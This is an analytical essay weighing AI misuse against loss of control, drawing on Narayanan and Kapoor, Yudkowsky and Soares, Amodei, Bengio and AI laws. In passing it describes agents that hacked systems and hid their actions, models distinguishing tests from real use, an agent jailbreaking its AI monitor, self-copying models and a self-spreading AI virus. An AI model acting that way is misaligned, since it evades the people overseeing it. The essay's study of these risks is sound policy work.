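Narayanan and Kapoor base their reasoning about loss of control on how organisations adopt technology. A company tries a system on less important decisions before letting it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call catastrophic misalignment, in which advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against people's intentions, "(by far) the most speculative"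 of the risks they discuss.

By "speculative", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out an impact. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement could show that it will never happen. The distinction is useful, but a speculative risk can still be urgent. A 2% chance of an asteroid hitting the Earth is a good reason to keep measuring, and they want more research on AI risks too.

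"Misuse first" describes their position only roughly. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and damage to democracy matter far more than catastrophes from either misuse or misaligned AI. They favour defences against misuse that are outside the model, and they expect these to help against misaligned AI too.

In summer 2026, companies let hacking agents reach the internet before anyone had shown that the agents would stay within bounds. The argument assumes that organisations will avoid this kind of mistake. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

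They still think the incidents support their expectation that trouble will build up gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. That is a fair description of the agents of 2026, but it is reassuring about later agents only if those are just as bad at hiding their behaviour. Bengio and colleagues had already reported that models were getting better at telling tests from real use.

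### A mistake that nobody gets to correct

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put loss of control first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence (an AI system better than humans at almost every mental task) would kill everyone if built with anything like present methods.

Developers adjust an AI system's weights until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy. People then invented sweeteners that provide almost none. A superintelligence might likewise want something that only resembled what its developers had rewarded. It would need resources to get what it wanted, people would be in the way, and it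 could outwit them. Engineers usually improve a design by studying its failures, but they could not do so here because nobody would survive.

On this view, who builds a superintelligence hardly matters, because a terrorist or a dictator couldn't control it either. According to Clark's (2025) summary in *Import AI 435*, *Control Inversion* similarly argues that AI systems will ultimately absorb power from people instead of giving it to them. If so, people could barely misuse very advanced AI, because misuse requires a system that obeys them.

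In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that the usual argument for inevitable disaster mistakes "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. The argument assumes that an AI system will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from. This finding makes that scenario less likely, but Amodei doesn't find it very comforting, since a model might also do something destructive because it has absorbed stories about AI rebellions or concluded that it is playing a video game.

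Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, is harder to assign to either side. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with several co-authors, warns of dangers ranging from misuse to an irreversible loss of human control, but its proposed remedy is aimed mainly at loss of control. The remedy is a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without having goals or taking actions. It could also check other AI systems by estimating how likely each proposed action was to cause harm. This check should catch harmful actions whether an agent is working for a criminal or acting on its own.

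Bengio called the gap between AI's progress and society's ability to put safeguards in place a critical challenge, in a February 2026 statement quoted in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. His concern applies equally to misuse and loss of control.

### Treating the two risks together

Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations in the 2026 report. They devote 26 pages to malicious use and eight to loss of control, which probably reflects how much evidence there was to review. They describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is worse for loss of control, because fraud victims can report what happened to them, but there might be no conclusive proof that people can lose control of advanced AI until they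 have already lost it.

Amodei argues for working on both misuse and loss of control. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million AI "geniuses" appeared in a data centre around 2027. They might have hostile aims of their own. If they obeyed orders, terrorists might use them, or a government might seize power with their help. Solving one of these problems would leave the others.

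Amodei argues that few people have both the ability and the motive to carry out a mass terrorist attack. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, so few such people want to do it. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill, which a model could supply by guiding him through every step. Amodei concedes that most such loners may lack the patience for a project that takes months, but he thinks this is weak protection when one success could kill millions.

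Amodei worries even more about misuse by powerful organisations, above all the Chinese government but also AI companies. An organisation that runs its own model doesn't have to jailbreak it, so the argument from jailbreaks leaves out the misuse he considers most dangerous.

Amodei runs a company that sells AI and promotes its safety, so he has an interest in the view that careful developers can manage the danger. His position has also become more cautious. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers must increase models' capabilities more slowly.

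### Likelihood, scale and time

If small harms count, misuse is clearly more likely than loss of control, because criminals already use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, but that is little reassurance about misuse. They note in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. For catastrophes, the two risks are much closer, and the experts in the Delphi study put misuse only slightly ahead.

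A typical loss-of-control catastrophe would be worse than a typical misuse catastrophe, but misuse could also cause extinction. Amodei gives the example of mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Existing life might be unable to digest these organisms, so they could spread without limit. A group of scientists concluded in 2024 that researchers could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. A very capable model might help someone do it sooner.

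Most misuse is easier to recover from than loss of control. A hospital can restore stolen or locked files from a backup, and a country can rebuild after an epidemic, although it can't bring back the people who died. If AI systems took control, people would lose the ability to repair the damage. However, a dictatorship that used AI to keep power might last as long as control by AI systems. Dictators today depend on soldiers and police who sometimes refuse orders, and Amodei points out that AI could remove this limit on their power.

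The urgency of a risk depends on how long the remedy takes as well as how soon the harm could come. Misuse seems to have the nearer deadline because it is happening now, but some of the remedies are also quick. The PHP team, for example, needed ten weeks to prepare its repair. If powerful AI is one or two years away, as Amodei thinks possible, and researchers need five years to learn how to make it reliably safe, they are already late. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the big changes will take decades, researchers have time to learn from smaller failures.

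Step 6 depends most directly on what extra effort would achieve, and people who usually agree may disagree about that. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers' choices largely determine both risks. Misuse depends on which safeguards they build and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how they train a model, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

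Kapoor and Narayanan would spend more on control, meaning measures that limit what an AI system can do, whatever its aims, than on alignment. They say known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect research on either to be ready in time for a superintelligence, so they want an international treaty to stop anyone from building one. Someone could therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that loss of control is by far the larger risk and still see little point in funding more alignment research.

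### A million deaths or eight billion

Suppose misuse of AI has a 10% chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 10% of a million, or 100,000. Loss of control that killed all eight billion people alive would have the same expected number if its probability were only 1 in 80,000:

0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 = 8,000,000,000 ÷ 80,000

By this calculation, anyone who thinks the probability of extinction through loss of control is higher than 1 in 80,000 should worry about it more than about the attack. At 1%, the expected loss would be 80 million deaths, 800 times as many as from the attack.

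This calculation is a good reply to the claim that misuse must come first because it is more likely. But it favours whichever risk has the worse worst case, and that might be misuse. If misuse also had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone, perhaps through mirror life, that would add eight million expected deaths, 80 times the expected deaths from the million-death attack. Anyone who uses this calculation to put loss of control first also has to show that misuse is very unlikely to cause extinction.

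Spending decisions depend on how much a programme reduces a risk. If a programme cut the chance of the million-death attack from 10% to 9%, it would save 10,000 lives on average. To save as many, a programme against loss of control would have to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 800,000, a change too small for any experiment to detect.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of making policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. An AI catastrophe has no similar past cases and no precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements that often differ by factors of ten or more. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 8 million instead of 1 in 80,000, the expected loss would be a hundredth of the loss from the attack, and nobody has good enough evidence to choose between those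 two probabilities.

They also object on political grounds, arguing that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as a guess about extinction.

A related worry in philosophy is Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky himself coined. A stranger demands a passer-by's wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if the passer-by refuses. If the passer-by thinks there is even one chance in a billion that the threat is real, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 deaths, so an expected-value calculation favors handing over the wallet. Since the stranger can always name a larger number, a person who reasons this way can be talked into anything.

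The usual reply is that people worried about loss of control don't think the probability is tiny. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain if someone builds a superintelligence. Even Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that fears of an AI takeover are exaggerated, put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%. Most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing, and they wouldn't see this as like paying the mugger.

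A government that declines to estimate a risk must still decide how much to spend on it, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as if the risk were negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, whoever is right. This works well until two measures conflict. For example, they recommend that governments cautiously encourage open model releases for now, while accepting that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. That recommendation makes sense only if they consider an uncontrollable superintelligence fairly unlikely, so they have made a rough estimate without giving a number.

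The arithmetic is therefore most useful for checking whether an argument has ignored the size of a disaster. It works poorly for dividing a budget, because the answer depends almost entirely on numbers nobody knows.

### What jailbreaks show about a model's values

Some people argue that jailbreaks are themselves evidence of a loss-of-control problem. A model that had really learned not to help with weapons would refuse however the user phrased the request. If rewording the request makes it help, training may have taught it only a surface habit, and its other good behaviour might be just as shallow.

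*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct support for this. It compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mainly changed the first few tokens of their answers. Later in an answer, the models behaved much more as they had before the training. Training that reached further into the answer made the models more resistant to several common attacks, so the training method caused some of this shallowness.

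Pope and Belrose reply that a jailbreak is a case of a human controlling an AI. In their view, the model is too obedient to the user, against its developer's wishes, and this is no sign that it has aims of its own. They also argue that developers have far more control over an AI system than parents or governments have over a person, because developers can read and adjust everything inside the system.

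A jailbroken chatbot is not an AI system escaping human control. A jailbreak typically gives a user something they asked for, such as a bomb recipe, and a model that simply follows instructions would do the same. Misuse is a natural way for such a model to fail, while severe loss of control requires a model that keeps doing something nobody asked for.

But a jailbreak also shows that a trained rule can fail in circumstances the developer did not foresee, and this can happen even without an attacker. The hackers who used Claude Code for espionage told it that their targets were part of an authorised test, but Claude Mythos 5 reached a similar conclusion about a real person without being told.

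A high jailbreak rate is weak evidence that a model will misbehave by itself, because attackers search for weaknesses that ordinary users would rarely hit by accident. Suppose one input in ten million makes a model abandon its training. An attacker who finds one can use it every day. Ordinary users sending a billion messages a day would hit such inputs about 100 times a day, mostly when nothing dangerous was at stake.

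Jailbreaks could matter more directly to loss of control if companies use one AI system to watch another. A misbehaving agent might write something that jailbreaks its monitor, which would then approve actions it should have reported. No human would be controlling the AI in that case, so Pope and Belrose's reply would not apply.

Much of the recent progress in resisting jailbreaks comes from classifiers, which leave the model itself unchanged, so it should not be read as an improvement in the model's values. A company could use classifiers to reduce successful jailbreaks to almost zero and still have a model that ignores its limits when it works as an agent, especially if the classifiers screen only for content about weapons.

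### People who set an AI system loose

Some disasters would be both misuse and loss of control. In April 2023 someone gave an early AI agent, nicknamed ChaosGPT, a list of goals that included destroying humanity, and told it to keep going without asking permission. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter. The model behind it was far too weak to do any harm, but someone could easily give the same instructions to a more capable one.

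In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a more worrying example, a prototype computer virus that researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions built in a laboratory. The virus uses an open-weight model to break into computers, then runs the model on those computers' processors to work out how to infect more.

If a criminal released something like this, that would be misuse. Within days it might also be loss of control, because the criminal might be unable to stop it. No company could close an account or switch the model off, since the virus would be running on hijacked machines. Security teams would have to remove it from each machine and fix the flaws it used, as they do with ordinary viruses, but this one could look for new flaws in the meantime.

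Cases like these make it harder to rank the two risks. Suppose 30% of loss-of-control disasters would begin with someone deliberately setting an AI system loose. Stopping all such people would then remove 30% of the loss-of-control risk, but a budget that listed the work under "misuse" would not show this benefit. Refusal training and account bans can help only before the system is running by itself.

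### Measures that help with both and measures that compete

Many of the most useful measures don't require a decision about which risk comes first:

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software and protecting infrastructure | Leaves criminals fewer ways in | Leaves a misbehaving agent fewer ways in |
| Monitoring what models do | Can reveal criminal customers | Can reveal agents that exceed their instructions |
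| Guarding a model's weights | Keeps thieves from stripping its safeguards | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Checking customers' identities | Makes bans and prosecution more effective | Does little if the customer is honest |
| Training models to follow people's intentions | Can make them more useful to malicious people | Reduces the risk if the training works |
| Releasing weights | Helps defenders but removes the developer's safeguards | Means that nobody can recall a dangerous model |
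| Keeping advanced AI in a few hands | Keeps it from most criminals but lets its owners abuse it | Makes it easier for governments to supervise |

Narayanan and Kapoor add incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems to the measures that help in either case. Several of Amodei's legislative proposals would also help in either case. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. The assessments, tests and evaluators could uncover either danger. The speed limit is mainly a precaution against loss of control, although slower progress would also give defenders more time to repair software.

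The sharpest conflict is over who should have powerful AI. Letting only a few closely watched developers build it makes sense if the main danger is a superintelligence, but concentrating AI in a few companies or governments could make things worse if the main danger is people who abuse power. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many products rely on one model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them.

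They also doubt that restrictions would last. In their 2026 essay, they say limits on access might usefully give defenders a few months to prepare, but open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open models, then access to capable closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Nuclear controls worked partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and AI has no equivalent bottleneck.

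That is a strong argument against relying on restrictions alone, but it doesn't rebut Yudkowsky and Soares, who accept that a ban would be extremely demanding and think the alternative is extinction.

Another conflict concerns how much a model should know about its users. A chatbot that could read someone's search history might be better at telling whether a question about poison came from a novelist or a poisoner. But it would also hold more private data and make more decisions by itself, which would make a misbehaving or hijacked system more dangerous. Security engineers normally give each program only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to argue that asking models to police their users could increase the risk of losing control of the models.

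Amodei describes similar tensions. Developing AI slowly and carefully reduces the risk of losing control but might let an authoritarian country take the lead. Watching everybody closely enough to stop every bioterrorist could turn a democracy into a surveillance state.

### How laws divide attention

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four risks that makers of the most advanced models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last three mainly concern misuse, but that doesn't make loss of control a lower priority, because developers must take the same steps for each risk, including testing the model, deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable and adding safeguards.

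California's SB 53, a 2025 law whose main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, includes both misuse and loss of control in one definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In the incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

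If a criminal used a model to attack a power grid and approved every important step, the last condition might exclude the attack because a human oversaw it, even if it caused $2 billion in damage. The definition would cover the same attack if the model had acted alone. For cyberattacks, then, the law's definition of catastrophe is closer to loss of control than to ordinary misuse.

Lawmakers were already considering loss of control well before the incidents of summer 2026. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists SB 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill, among several recent legal frameworks that address it.

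Britain has since made loss of control its main theme. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, and plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Disclosure and independent checks could also help against misuse, but the proposal is still a non-binding set of aims for negotiation.

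The European code and SB 53 both regulate AI developers, so they do little for the defences outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, such as screening DNA orders. Amodei notes that US federal law does not require suppliers to screen orders, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus.
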